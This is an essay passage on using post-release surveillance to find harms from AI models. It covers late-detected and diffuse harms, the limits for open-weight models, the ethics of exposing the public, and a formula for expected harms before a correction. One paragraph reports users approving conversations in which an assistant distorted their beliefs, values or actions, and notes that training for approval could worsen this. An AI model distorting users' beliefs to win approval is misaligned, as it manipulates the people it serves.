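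### Harm that surveillance catches too late or never

Surveillance works best for harms that people notice quickly and can recover from. If a wrong dose kills newborns and 1% of the deaths lead to a report, an average of 100 newborns will have died by the time the first report arrives. If a model helps someone start a pandemic, the first event is already a catastrophe. Developers have to deal with such harms before release, by showing that the model lacks the ability or by restricting access to it.

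People may never report harm that is slow or diffuse. In the US trial where access to an AI tutor lowered grades, students could not have reported the loss because they did not know what grades they would have got without the tutor. The researchers found it by comparing groups. Biased hiring is also detected through such comparisons rather than through complaints.

Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with a moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. Some users later regretted messages that Claude had written for them, and one cluster of these conversations included the phrase "it wasn't me". A developer who relies mainly on complaints to find such problems would miss most of them, and one who trains the model to earn approval might make them worse. Conversations with this potential for distortion became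 more common in users' feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models had changed or different users had begun giving feedback.

Much of this procedure doesn't work for open-weight models. When a hospital runs a downloaded model on its own computers, the developer receives no logs, can't estimate how many times the model was used for each problem reported, and can't correct the hospital's copy. The developer can publish a better version, but the hospital has to notice and install it. Companies that host open models for customers could do some of the monitoring. People who deliberately remove a model's safeguards are unlikely to report what happens afterwards.

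### Who bears the risk of discovery

The main objection to relying on surveillance is that it exposes the public to dangers in order to find them. Volunteers in a drug trial learn about the risks and agree to take them, and doctors watch them closely. When a parent asks an AI system about a child's fever, neither the parent nor the child has agreed to take such risks. The developer also earns money from the product while the problem goes unnoticed.

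This is a strong objection to replacing tests with surveillance, but a weaker one to adding surveillance after them. To show before release that a harm occurs in fewer than one in 100,000 uses in a single context, a tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. That is possible with cheap automated tests but not with real patients, so some dangers will become visible only in use. Withholding every model until its safety was beyond doubt would also deprive people of good answers, some of which prevent harm.

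A developer can at least estimate the price in advance. If it investigates after *k* reports, a share *r* of harms leads to a report, the model harms *λ* people a month and a correction takes *T* months, the expected number of people harmed before the correction is about

*k*/*r* + *λT*

With three reports, a reporting rate of 1%, 50 harms a month and one month for the correction, this comes to 350 people. A reporting rate of 10% would reduce it to 80. Log analysis could make the first term very small, and then the speed of the correction would matter most. The developer can also release a new feature to 1% of users first, which reduces *λ* from 50 to 0.5, but a rare harm may then not show up for months.

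For an assistant that gives millions of people good advice, 80 cases of harm may be acceptable if the harm is a stomach ache, but are far too many if it is the death of a newborn. A hospital pharmacy should therefore test the model on its own cases before anyone relies on a dose it suggests.
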